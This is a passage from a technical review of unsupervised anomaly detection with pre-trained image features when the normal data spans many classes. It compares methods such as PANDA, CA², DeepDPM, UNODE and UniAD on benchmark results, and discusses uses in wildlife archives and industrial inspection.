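*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) tested PANDA with five CIFAR-10 classes as normal data and the other five as anomalies. The results show how much the choice of classes matters when their number stays the same, but not whether adaptation helped, because the paper reports no frozen nearest-neighbour score. PANDA scored 66.6% when the normal classes were aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. In that split, the anomalies include trucks, dogs and horses, which resemble the normal cars, cats and deer. PANDA scored 77.1% when the normal classes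 were aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships, so that cars, trucks, cats and dogs were all anomalies. It scored about 73% on the other two splits.

Zhiyuan You and colleagues also varied the number of classes while keeping the test images fixed. They trained a separate detector for each of MVTec's 15 industrial products, then trained one detector on all 15 together without labels. PaDiM, which fits a Gaussian distribution to a frozen network's features at each position in the image, fell from 95.5% to 84.2%. Because the network is frozen, the drop must come from PaDiM's scoring rule, which assumes one kind of product.

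The mean-shifted loss did better when Cohen and colleagues used all ten CIFAR-10 classes as unlabelled normal data. It beat frozen features on every set of anomalies they tried, including gains of 3.5 points on CIFAR-100, 2.4 on house numbers, and 1.9 and 5.9 on two versions of a scene dataset. However, the training length was chosen using test results.

### From 2 to 1,024 normal classes

Before 2023, tests without labels had used at most 30 normal classes. Zhang and colleagues started with one class and doubled the number ten times, to 1,024. They took the normal images from seven broad areas of a large image collection, including mammals, cars, food and household goods. The anomalies were the same in every test and came from the 64 classes of NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), none of which is among the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories.

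All the detectors started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues compared frozen features with PANDA, ADIB (outlier exposure with a penalty on drift), the pseudo-label method, the mean-shifted loss and their own method, CA². CA² pulls each image toward its nearest neighbours. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Normal classes | Frozen | PANDA | ADIB | Pseudo-labels | Mean-shifted | CA² |
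|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| 8 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| 32 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| 128 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| 256 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| 512 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| 1,024 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 78.6 |

The largest effect is in the first column, where the score with frozen features fell by almost 22 points between 2 classes and 1,024. No adaptation method changed the score at 1,024 classes by more than 3 points. As an archive grows more varied, the detector therefore gets much worse whether or not its owner fine-tunes it.

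Part of that decline comes from the way the dataset was built. Zhang and colleagues added the classes with the most images first, so the average number of training images per class fell from 347 to 113 as the number of classes rose to 1,024. The experiment can't separate the effect of more variety from the effect of fewer images per class, though a real archive of many species would probably have both problems.

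The 2-class results are also sensitive to individual images. Subtracting from the published totals leaves only about 40 normal images in the 2-class test, against about 3,860 anomalies. Each normal image is therefore in 2.5% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC, so a single unusual one could account for every difference between methods in the first row.

### PANDA's small loss and ADIB's early gain

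Zhang and colleagues conclude that PANDA degrades the features when there are more than 128 classes. With 256 or more classes, PANDA's AUROC was lower than the frozen baseline's, but by at most 0.4 points. At 1,024 classes, it was 75.3%, compared with 75.6% for the baseline.

FPR95, for which lower is better, improved in the same three tests.

| Normal classes | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, PANDA | Change in AUROC |
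|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 68.6 | 65.5 | −0.4 |
| 512 | 76.5 | 73.4 | −0.1 |
| 1,024 | 81.0 | 76.4 | −0.3 |

Both measures can be right, because PANDA must have pushed more anomalies past the threshold while ranking other anomalies slightly worse. For a service that refers 5% of images of known species to its experts, PANDA would have been the better detector at 1,024 classes. With the same number of false alarms, it would have caught about 180 more of the 3,860 anomalies, though it would still have missed three quarters of them.

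PANDA's nearly constant scores are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate and reported results from the best checkpoint. A network changes little early in slow training, so a checkpoint from that stage is almost identical to the frozen network. This procedure would tend to produce scores within half a point of the baseline even if longer training ruined the features.

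Measuring only every ten epochs may also have understated PANDA's best results with the largest numbers of classes. With PANDA's usual batches of 32, ten epochs come to about 220 weight updates for 2 classes and 36,000 for 1,024, while PANDA's own short schedule has 2,300. A brief improvement could therefore have appeared and disappeared before the first measurement, although the lower learning rate would have slowed this down.

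ADIB behaved differently. With 8 normal classes, it halved the remaining error and cut FPR95 from 24.8% to 7.7%. By 128 classes the benefit had vanished, and beyond that ADIB was worse than frozen features on both measures. Zhang and colleagues argue that training outliers unlike the real anomalies help only when the frozen features already separate normal images from anomalies well. The choice of outliers may also have contributed. They were small pictures from CIFAR-100, which show mammals, vehicles, household objects and other subjects. The more of these subjects the normal data covers, the more often ADIB trains the network to reject content it should accept.

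A better choice of outliers might have changed the result. You et al. tested FCDD, a detector related to the hypersphere classifier, with five normal classes from CIFAR-10. Adding 10,000 CIFAR-100 images as outliers raised its average from 55.8% to 78.9%. Those outliers matched the anomalies in size and style.

### Does the mean-shifted loss improve with more classes?

A contrastive loss should do better with more classes, because fewer of the pairs it pushes apart come from the same class. The results seem to fit this. The mean-shifted loss did not improve on frozen features with 2 or 4 classes, but it gained 0.6 points with 32 and 1.9 with 1,024.

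But the frozen detector also made more errors as the number of classes grew, so there was more error for the mean-shifted loss to remove. The loss removed about 8% of the error both with 8 classes (0.3 of 4.0 points) and with 1,024 (1.9 of 24.4). In between, it removed 6% to 8%, except at 256 classes, where it removed 2%. So the loss became useful somewhere between 4 and 8 classes and then stayed about equally useful, which gives little support to the prediction that it would keep improving.

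Even the 8% may be too high, because Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the frozen baseline here used unit-length features. In the nine-class CIFAR-10 test, scaling features to unit length added 4.2 points by itself, more than twice the mean-shifted loss's best gain in this experiment.

### Fifty clusters for a thousand classes

The only large failure in the table is the pseudo-label method's loss of 2.1 points at 1,024 classes. Cohen and colleagues had found that 10, 20 or 30 clusters worked almost equally well for 30 classes, each scoring about 5 points above frozen features. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues used a number of clusters much further from the true number of classes. They tried five settings and used the best one, 50 clusters, throughout.

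| Normal classes | Ratio with 50 clusters | Change in AUROC from frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 clusters per class | −0.2 |
| 4 | 12.5 clusters per class | +0.3 |
| 16 | 3 clusters per class | +1.1 |
| 64 | 1.3 classes per cluster | +1.0 |
| 128 | 2.6 classes per cluster | +1.8 |
| 256 | 5 classes per cluster | +1.7 |
| 512 | 10 classes per cluster | +1.4 |
| 1,024 | 20 classes per cluster | −2.1 |

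Cohen and colleagues' three settings had between one and three classes per cluster, well within the range where the method also helped here. The method still worked with ten classes per cluster, more than Zhang and colleagues' own description of its assumption suggests it could tolerate.

The sudden change between 512 and 1,024 classes is harder to explain, because the ratio only doubled while the change in AUROC shifted by 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to mistakes in the pseudo-labels, which get worse when the number of clusters is far from the number of classes. Having fewer images per class could add to this, since each image is then more likely to have neighbours from another class. The FPR95 also got worse, from 81.0% to 84.6%, so the failure appears in both measures.

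They give no separate score for 500 clusters at 1,024 classes. The experiment shows that one fixed number of clusters doesn't work for archives of every size, but it leaves open whether pseudo-labels could work for a thousand classes with a suitable number. The owner of an unsorted archive would still have to find that number without anomalies to test on.

### One narrow class

At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues treated a single narrow category of animal as normal and a closely related one as the anomaly. They trained on about 10,000 images from DyML-Animal, a dataset that labels animals at several levels of detail.

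| Method | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen features | 78.6 |
| PANDA | 84.6 |
| ADIB | 78.3 |
| Pseudo-labels | 78.8 |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | 79.8 |
| CA² | 84.8 |

PANDA barely changed the score with several normal classes, but it cut the remaining error by 28% when the data fitted its assumption. The mean-shifted loss gained only 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this small gain to the loss separating images that belong together, since normal images in a narrow category are so alike.

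A narrow normal class can't be the whole reason, because the mean-shifted loss did slightly better than PANDA on the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100. The anomalies in that test came from the 99 other classes, most of which were easy to tell from the normal one. In the animal test, they all came from a closely related class, so if the normal group spread out at all, it would move closer to the anomalies. Near-distribution anomalies may therefore be what exposes the weakness of the contrastive loss.

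This comparison also uses only one pair of categories, so we can't tell how much the ranking would vary with another pair. PANDA's 84.6% again comes from its best checkpoint, and its score fell after that.

### How often does adaptation fail?

A method can fail by making the detector worse than it would be with frozen features, or merely by losing most of the gain it had with one class. The next table counts failures of the first kind in the many-class tests that include a frozen baseline. It covers Zhang and colleagues' ten class counts, the tests by Cohen and Avidan and by Reiss and Hoshen, and Cohen and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 as normal data. For nine-class CIFAR-10, the baseline uses features scaled to unit length.

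| Method | Comparisons | AUROC below frozen | Below by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Pseudo-labels | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| ADIB | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Adaptation made the detector worse in 13 of 63 comparisons, and by a point or more in 5. That is too few to say that it "often fails" if failing means a loss of a point or more. The phrase can fairly describe fine-tuning that isn't worth the effort, since PANDA never gained more than 0.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests with 2 to 1,024 classes.

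Adaptation probably does harm more often than the count indicates. Many of the comparisons come from the method's inventors or use its best checkpoint, and both practices hide losses. Cohen and Avidan invented neither PANDA nor the mean-shifted loss and don't report picking checkpoints for them, though they did have a rival method to promote. In their tests on three new datasets, adapted features scored more than 3 points below frozen ones in three of six comparisons.

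## Can features be adapted without knowing how many classes there are?

The center loss can harm detection on a varied archive because it draws every species toward the same point. If the owner knew the class $y_i$ of each image, the remedy would be to use one center per class:

$$L_{\text{classes}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) - c_{y_i} \rVert^2 .$$

When each center is the average frozen feature of its class, this loss starts out as the within-class part of the center loss, without the part that pulls species together. But someone with an unsorted archive doesn't know the classes or which images belong to them. In CA², Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every image its own target.

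### A target for every image

Pre-trained features tend to place images of the same class near one another, so the average of an image's nearest neighbours should lie fairly close to the center of its class. Let $\mathcal{N}(i)$ be the $k$ normal images whose frozen features are closest to those of image $i$. The class centers give way to neighbour averages:

$$L_{\text{neighbours}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) - \kappa(x_i) \rVert^2 , \qquad \kappa(x_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} f_0(x_j) .$$

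Zhang and colleagues use $k = 5$. An earlier method, *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021), also looks up each image's most similar frozen features, but it passes them through a learned projection and an attention layer. CA² averages them and fine-tunes the network.

CA² finds the neighbours once, before training, and keeps the targets fixed. If the targets moved with the features, a constant output would match every target and give zero loss. With fixed targets, the best constant output is the average of all the targets, and its loss equals their variance. That variance is large when the archive contains well-separated groups, so collapsing to a constant output is a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore omit PANDA's weight penalty and early stopping.

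The ordinary center loss is the special case where $k = N$ and each image counts among its own neighbours. Every target is then the average frozen feature of the whole archive, which is PANDA's $c$. The targets have no variance, so a constant output is again the best solution.

Zhang and colleagues also cite the similar scores of CA² and PANDA on one narrow class of animal as a sign that PANDA is a special case of CA². The formula is better evidence for this than the scores, because with about 10,000 training images and $k = 5$, CA² used thousands of different targets in that test, while PANDA uses only one.

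### Two clusters with a gap between them

Suppose the records hold four beetle photographs near (10, 0) and four moth photographs near (−10, 0). With $k = 3$, each beetle photograph's neighbours are the other three beetle photographs.

| Beetle photograph | Target under the center loss | Target under the neighbour loss |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | (0, 0) | (10.33, 0) |
| (11, 0) | (0, 0) | (9.67, 0) |
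| (10, 1) | (0, 0) | (10, −0.33) |
| (10, −1) | (0, 0) | (10, 0.33) |

The center loss pulls the beetle at (9, 0) nine units toward the moths, while the neighbour loss pulls it 1.33 units the other way, into its own group. No beetle's target includes a moth, so the neighbour loss does not pull beetles toward the moths, however many other species the archive contains.

If every photograph reached its target, the beetles would lie 0.33 units from their average instead of 1, and the average would stay at (10, 0). If an unrecorded species at (0, 0) stayed in place, the distance to its nearest neighbour would grow from 9 units to 9.67. The constant output has a loss of about 100 here, compared with 1.78 before any training.

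### Ignoring images at the edge of a cluster

Tightening a cluster can hurt detection when an unrecorded species closely resembles a recorded one. A few photographs at the edge of the recorded beetle's cluster may look much like the unrecorded beetle. As the network learns to move those photographs inward, it is likely to move photographs of the unrecorded beetle inward too.

CA² therefore trains only on images that already lie close to their targets. It scales features and targets to unit length, measures the cosine similarity between each image and its target, and takes the average similarity $\bar s$ before training. The threshold is

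$$\sigma = \bar s + \beta(1 - \bar s), \qquad \beta = 0.3 .$$

With an average similarity of 0.80, the threshold is 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.86. Suppose five images have similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55, which average 0.80. Only the first two count. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{CA²}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \cos\bigl(f(x_i), \kappa(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $w_i$ is 1 for images above the threshold and 0 for the rest. The threshold stays fixed, but CA² recalculates the weights during training, so an image can start to count once the network has moved it closer to its target.

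This rule discards a lot of data. At $\beta = 0$ the threshold is the average similarity, so any higher $\beta$ initially ignores every image with below-average similarity and some of the others.

### Which settings matter?

Zhang and colleagues varied the settings on their data with 512 normal classes, where each class has about 149 training images on average.

| Neighbours $k$ | Edge setting $\beta$ | AUROC (%) |
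|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | 78.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 80.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 80.7 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 80.4 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 79.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 79.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 80.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 78.9 |

The number of neighbours hardly matters between 2 and 10. With 20, the gain shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.3, even though an average class contains several times that many images. Zhang and colleagues explain that images at the edge of a class pick up neighbours from outside it.

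The edge setting, $\beta$, matters more. At $\beta = 0$, CA² keeps less than a third of its gain because the score rises and then falls during training. Without any edge rule, the AUROC also drops quickly after its peak. At $\beta = 0.9$, so few images count that most features barely change. The default values of $k$ and $\beta$ are the best in the table, but they are ranked by AUROC on test anomalies, so a user with a different archive may gain somewhat less.

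The choice of starting network made the largest difference. In the next table, "self-supervised" means the network learned from unlabelled images, here with a contrastive method called MoCo v3.

| Pre-trained network | Frozen | After CA² | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, trained with labels | 79.0 | 81.7 | 13% |
| ViT-Base, trained with labels | 86.2 | 88.6 | 17% |
| ViT-Base, self-supervised | 80.4 | 82.7 | 12% |
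| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 66.4 | 66.7 | 1% |

CA² produced almost no gain for the self-supervised ResNet-50, whose features separate normal images from anomalies poorly and so most need improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to unreliable neighbours. Self-supervision alone does not explain it, since the ViT trained in the same way gained 2.3 points. With weak features, detection also improved briefly and then deteriorated fast, so it is again necessary to decide when to stop training.

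### Does CA² really make no assumption about classes?

CA² used the same neighbour count and edge setting in all tests from 2 to 1,024 classes. It beat frozen features at all ten sizes, removing 11% to 25% of the remaining error, and lowered FPR95 every time. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal data, it raised the score of unit-length features from 95.8% to 97.2%, the same score as the mean-shifted loss. This is good evidence that a user doesn't need to know the number of classes.

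The two settings still encode a local scale. Choosing $k = 5$ assumes that an image has five relevant neighbours, so if a species has fewer than six photographs, some of their neighbours must come from other species. Suppose a rare moth has four photographs with identical features. Each has three neighbours of its own species and two from a second species, whose features have the same length but lie at a right angle to the moth's. The target then points 34 degrees away from the moth's features, with a similarity of 3/√13 ≈ 0.83. At a threshold of 0.86, CA² ignores these photographs. But if the last two neighbours come from two different species, and the features of all three species are at right angles to one another, the similarity is 3/√11 ≈ 0.90, and training pulls the moth's features toward a mixture of the three species.

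The edge rule has a similar difficulty because it applies one threshold to the whole archive. Suppose half the photographs show a uniform beetle, with similarities near 0.90, and half show a variable butterfly, with similarities near 0.70. The threshold is again 0.86, so CA² treats every butterfly photograph as an edge and ignores it. *SoftPatch+* (2024), a method for cleaning industrial inspection data, describes the same weakness in nearest-neighbour distances, which can make members of sparser clusters look like noise. Ignoring the butterfly does not directly harm it, but its features don't tighten as the beetle's do, so it may cause a growing share of the false alarms.

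The published tests include few classes with only a handful of training images. Even the last 512 classes that Zhang and colleagues added averaged about 77 training images each. A long tail of species with three or four photographs each has not been tested.

The groups that CA² tightens also need not be classes. Plots of the features show more small groups after training than before, some of which match finer categories. To check whether the classes stayed distinct, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features, this time with the true labels. Its accuracy rose from 87.1% to 87.9% with 64 classes and from 48.9% to 49.2% with 1,024, so CA² preserved the differences between classes. The low accuracy with 1,024 classes also suggests that many neighbours belonged to other classes. Detection still improved by 3 points, so neighbours from a closely related class may be good enough.

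The neighbour search is another limitation. The largest test has 115,692 images, which makes about 6.7 billion pairs to compare, and Zhang and colleagues expect the search to become extremely slow for archives of a billion images.

### Estimating the number of clusters

Another approach keeps pseudo-labels and lets the clustering algorithm find the number of clusters. *DeepDPM* (Ronen, Finder and Freifeld, 2022) does this by splitting and merging clusters during training. It models each cluster as a Gaussian and provisionally divides it into two subclusters. Every few epochs, it evaluates either splitting clusters into their subclusters or merging each cluster with one of its three nearest neighbours.

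For a cluster $X$ of $n$ images with subclusters $X_1$ and $X_2$ of $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, DeepDPM accepts the split with probability $\min(1, H)$, where

$$H = \alpha\, \frac{\Gamma(n_1)\, m(X_1)\; \Gamma(n_2)\, m(X_2)}{\Gamma(n)\, m(X)} .$$

Here $m$ measures how well a single Gaussian explains a set of features, $\Gamma(n)$ is $(n-1)!$, and $\alpha$ sets how readily new clusters form. For a merge, the ratio is inverted. Splitting ten images into two fives gives a factorial term of 24 × 24/362,880 = 1/630, so with $\alpha = 1$, two Gaussians must explain the images 630 times better than one does before the split is certain. A cluster that mixes beetles and moths can easily pass this test, because one Gaussian has to cover the gap between them, but a compact cluster of beetles usually can't.

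Ronen and colleagues tested the method on 50 ImageNet classes, once with equal class sizes and once with unequal ones, and started it from 10 clusters. For comparison, they ran SCAN with many numbers of clusters and chose the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are.

| Method (true number of classes: 50) | Clusters, equal classes | Clusters, unequal classes |
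|---|---|---|
| SCAN, best silhouette score | 70 | 40 |
| DeepDPM, features fixed | 52.0 | 43.7 |
| DeepDPM, features updated during clustering | 55.3 | 46.3 |

DeepDPM came closer to 50 and took about 11 hours on one graphics card, while the repeated SCAN runs took over three days. When classes differed in size, SCAN was most accurate when set to find only 30 clusters, apparently because it ignored many small classes. DeepDPM lets cluster sizes differ, which suits a wildlife archive. When classes were the same size, though, SCAN did better than DeepDPM if given the true number of classes or one close to it.

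On all of ImageNet, DeepDPM found 707 clusters for 1,000 classes. That count would be close enough for pseudo-labels, which still helped Zhang and colleagues' detectors when each cluster held ten classes. But only 25% of the images were in the right cluster, so estimating the number of classes doesn't solve the harder problem of sorting images into them. Ronen and colleagues did not test whether their clusters improve anomaly detection. They note that the count depends partly on $\alpha$ and on prior assumptions about the Gaussians, which they deliberately keep weak. They also note that poor features lead to poor clusters, so DeepDPM, like CA², depends on the starting network.

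Newer methods for estimating the number of classes mostly address other tasks. *ProtoAnomalyNCD* (2025) estimates how many kinds of industrial defect there are, not how many normal classes. *Focus and Supplement* (2026), also about defects, criticizes existing estimators for either training extra networks or repeatedly clustering all the data, which takes too much computation for large collections. Its own faster method requires some classes to be labeled already.

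### Choosing the outliers automatically

*Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2024) introduces UNODE, a method that doesn't need the number of classes because it never pushes the features of two normal images apart. The network pulls together the features of two mildly altered copies of an image and pushes them away from those of heavily altered copies of other images, which serve as artificial outliers. A binary classifier also learns to tell normal images from these outliers. The loss therefore doesn't depend on whether two beetles belong to the same species.

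Before training, UNODE chooses the heavy alterations from a list that includes rotation, blurring, added noise, blending two images, and CutPaste, which copies a patch of the image to another place. It applies each alteration to the normal images, computes pre-trained features, reduces them to one number per image and measures how far the distribution of these numbers has shifted. An alteration $m$ with shift $j_m$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{j_m}$. Three alterations with shifts of 2, 1 and 0.5 would get weights of 63%, 23% and 14%. During training, UNODE draws alterations at random with these weights and applies one or several in a row.

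The preference for large shifts fits poorly with the theory in the same paper. Suppose normal images and real anomalies follow bell curves centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier puts its boundary halfway between the normal images and its training outliers. If those outliers are also centred on 4, the boundary is at 2 and the detector misses about 2% of anomalies. If they are centred on 6, it misses 16%, and at 8 it misses half. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore want outliers close to the normal data, and rely on the alterations not corrupting the images too much.

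With a single normal class, UNODE averaged 92.2% over ten datasets, compared with 82.7% for frozen features. It gained most on house numbers (56.2% to 91.0%) and head CT scans (64.0% to 84.7%), and lost a point on Fashion-MNIST. A network trained from scratch did just as well, at 92.5%, so UNODE makes little use of pre-training.

It also did well with many unlabelled classes. The figures are AUROC in percent.

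| Normal data | Anomalies | CSI | PANDA | Mean-shifted | UNODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.0 | 67.1 | 79.6 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 97.8 | 49.9 | 86.6 | 83.3 |

The comparison has no baseline with frozen features, and the mean-shifted loss scored 10 points lower in the first row than when Cohen and colleagues ran the same test. UNODE's lead over the methods that adapt pre-trained features may therefore be partly due to how those methods were trained.

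Instead of an assumption about classes, UNODE relies on the assumption that its list of image alterations includes one that resembles real anomalies. On industrial products, CutPaste alone scored 95.0%, rotation alone 64.3%, and the automatic choice 95.9%, so nearly all the benefit came from including CutPaste, which imitates a surface defect. Hermary (2025), in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, objects that an altered normal image is not guaranteed to be a legitimate anomaly unless one already knows what normal images and anomalies look like. Hermary instead keeps the network frozen and creates artificial anomalies by perturbing the feature vectors. UNODE's list and automatic choice offer little assurance to a species service, because an unrecorded beetle is unlikely to look like a recorded one with a patch moved.

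### Later work

It is hard to find a direct successor to CA² from 2025 or 2026, meaning a fine-tuning method whose inventors tested it with the same settings on one class and on many. Some new detectors keep the older assumptions. Bershtman and Cohen's method still pulls all normal data toward one center. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) fine-tunes a recent network on pseudo-labelled normal images and synthetic anomalies, and scores a new image by the total probability it gets outside the normal classes. Its classifier has one output per normal class, so the number of normal classes has to be set beforehand.

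"Class-agnostic" also has a second meaning. *ResAD++* (2025) uses it to describe a detector that learns from several known classes and then works on a new one, given a few normal examples and no further training. A factory would not need to retrain such a detector for each product, but the method does not address an archive whose classes nobody has separated.

Other methods also work without class labels. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trains contrastive features, forms clusters from a graph of nearest neighbours and scores images by their Mahalanobis distance to the clusters. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and Petrusheva (2025) extract likely class names from large collections of text and use them with CLIP, so an archive's owner does not have to supply them. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026)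 uses features without adapting them, on the grounds that large frozen networks may already contain the structure needed for detection.

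## Which real uses break the assumptions?

Most tests have rearranged the classes of datasets such as CIFAR-10, where each picture shows one object and all classes are equally common. Real collections differ in several ways, including the number of classes. The table below lists uses that researchers have tested or proposed. None of the evidence comes from a detector in routine use.

| Use | Normal data | Assumption that fails | Evidence |
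|---|---|---|---|
| Species records, surveillance video | Many kinds of content, some far more common than others | One center, or clusters of similar size | Mostly illustration |
| Inspection of many products | Undamaged items of all the products | One kind of normal image | Benchmarks |
| Checks for missing or mismatched parts | Correct assemblies, sometimes in several variants | One class per product | Benchmark |
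| Everyday scenes | Photographs with several objects each | One object per image | Benchmark |
| Ear examinations | Healthy eardrums that look much alike | Differences between normal images are worth enlarging | Small clinical dataset |
| Monitoring of a radio telescope | Recordings from many kinds of observation | Features learned from photographs carry over | Recorded telescope data |
| New cameras or backgrounds | Familiar content under new conditions | Distance in feature space reflects content | Benchmarks |

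### Species records and surveillance video

It is still a prediction that assuming a single center or equal-sized clusters would harm detection in a wildlife archive. Zhang and colleagues used a general image collection for their controlled experiment on the number of classes, *P²OT* measured clustering rather than detection on iNaturalist photographs, and Liznerski and colleagues treated only one bird species at a time as normal.

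There is less evidence on surveillance. You et al. and *Learning to Detect Multi-class Anomalies with Just One Normal Image Prompt* (Gao, 2025) both list it as an application of anomaly detection, but neither tests on surveillance data.

Uneven class sizes would probably matter even more here than in a species archive. Suppose a camera watches a corridor that is empty in 95% of frames. Then at least 90% (0.95²) of the pairs that a contrastive loss pushes apart show the same empty corridor and differ only in noise and lighting. A cleaner who comes once a night is also normal, but she appears in so few frames that the detector might flag her.

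### One inspection model for many products

Factories have usually needed a separate detector for each product. "A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection" (You et al., 2022) introduced the unified setting, in which one detector learns from undamaged examples of all the products at once. The detector gets no product labels during training or afterwards.

An inspection system that covers several products has several classes of normal data, as a species archive does, but its anomalies are flaws in known objects rather than new categories. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) calls these local flaws sensory anomalies and distinguishes them from semantic anomalies, which belong to a different category. Most of a photograph of a bottle with a chipped rim looks normal, so the chip may barely change a feature vector for the whole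 image. Inspection systems therefore usually compare features position by position. They also have to take the product into account, because a hole is normal in a metal nut but a defect in a capsule.

UniAD (You et al.) keeps the pre-trained network frozen and trains a second network to reconstruct its features on normal images. A large reconstruction error at some position suggests a flaw there. But the second network may learn to copy its input. With a single layer, $y = xW + b$, setting $W$ to the identity matrix and $b$ to zero reproduces every feature exactly, including those of a chipped rim. The UniAD paper calls this the "identical shortcut". The center loss has the opposite trivial optimum, where the output is constant. In both cases the loss is zero and the detector can't tell a flawed image from a normal one.

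More varied training data makes the shortcut worse. When You et al. trained a simple reconstruction network on one MVTec product at a time, detection kept improving as the loss fell. When they trained it on all 15 together, the loss fell even lower, but detection peaked early and then got much worse. According to both *Dinomaly* (2024) and *CNC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), this happens because a network that has learned to reconstruct many kinds of normal detail also reconstructs details it was never trained on.

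UniAD makes copying harder in three ways. The first uses an attention layer, which builds its output from a weighted mixture of the features $x$ at all positions:

$$y = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{q x^\top}{\sqrt{C}}\right) x .$$

Here $C$ is the length of each feature vector, and $q$ is a set of learned queries shared by all images. To copy $x$, the weight matrix would have to be close to the identity, so each query would have to match the feature at its own position. Training fits the queries to normal images, so they match a flawed region poorly. UniAD also hides each position and its neighbours from the attention layer, and adds noise to the input so that copying it exactly no longer gives the correct output. Removing the queries from a plain version of the network lowered its detection score by 18.1 points. The full system reached an AUROC of 96.5% on the 15 products, compared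 with 88.1% for the next best method.

A unified score may also depend on product labels through how it is tested. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* reports that earlier unified methods trained on all products together but tested each one separately, and that their scores dropped noticeably on a mixed test set. Suppose a normal cable scores 5 and a damaged one 6, while a normal bottle scores 1 and a damaged one 2. Each product has an AUROC of 100% by itself. In the mixed set, the damaged bottle scores lower than the normal cable, so the AUROC falls to 75%, and no single threshold separates normal from damaged items for both products.

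The early remedies have done poorly in later tests. On *Real-IAD Variety* (2025), a large product benchmark, UniAD's performance dropped more than that of most other reconstruction methods. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) reports that adding noise does little to prevent copying on complex medical and industrial data. Newer systems have improved most at locating flaws. The next table compares pixel-level results, in percent, for UniAD and a system from *Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Scalable Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) on five MVTec products.

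| Product | AUROC, UniAD | AUROC, 2026 system | Average precision, UniAD | Average precision, 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 98.1 | 99.3 | 66.0 | 85.1 |
| Cable | 97.3 | 98.9 | 39.9 | 76.4 |
| Capsule | 98.5 | 99.2 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| Hazelnut | 98.1 | 99.6 | 55.2 | 83.6 |
| Metal nut | 94.8 | 97.6 | 55.5 | 75.0 |

The two systems look almost equal when measured by AUROC, because it doesn't account for how rare flawed pixels are. Average precision shows a gain of about 18 to 37 points.

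These benchmarks are still small compared with a species archive. *MambaADv2* (2026) uses three standard product collections, which have 15, 12 and 30 categories. Success with 30 products is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a thousand species, particularly because the anomalies in these collections are flaws and not new categories.

Real factories also add products over time. In *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection*, Kong, Song and colleagues (2026) train on a stream of normal images without storing old ones or marking when the product changes. They freeze the pre-trained network and train a linear layer on top to pull normal images of every product toward one fixed direction and artificially damaged copies toward the opposite one. This method again assumes a single center for normal images, but a constant output no longer minimises the loss, because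 the damaged copies need a different output. They report better detection than unified methods under the same streaming conditions. To locate flaws, however, they compare the frozen features of each image region with those of normal regions.

### Products with correct parts in the wrong combination

Some faulty products contain no damaged part. A box that should hold one pushpin in each compartment may have two in one compartment, or a bottle of cherry juice may carry a picture of an orange. These faults are called logical anomalies, and the standard test for them is MVTec LOCO, a dataset of images of five products.

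The system in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, by Efe and Temizel, combines pseudo-labels with a new form of outlier exposure. For each product, it works as follows:

1. A person describes the correct product, including which parts it has and how many.
2. A language model proposes 20 ways to break the description and writes an image-editing instruction for each.
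3. An image editor applies one instruction to each normal image. A person, helped by another model, discards edits that don't produce a valid anomaly.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the normal images into groups, using frozen features.
5. A classifier learns to predict the group of each normal image and the type of each synthetic anomaly.

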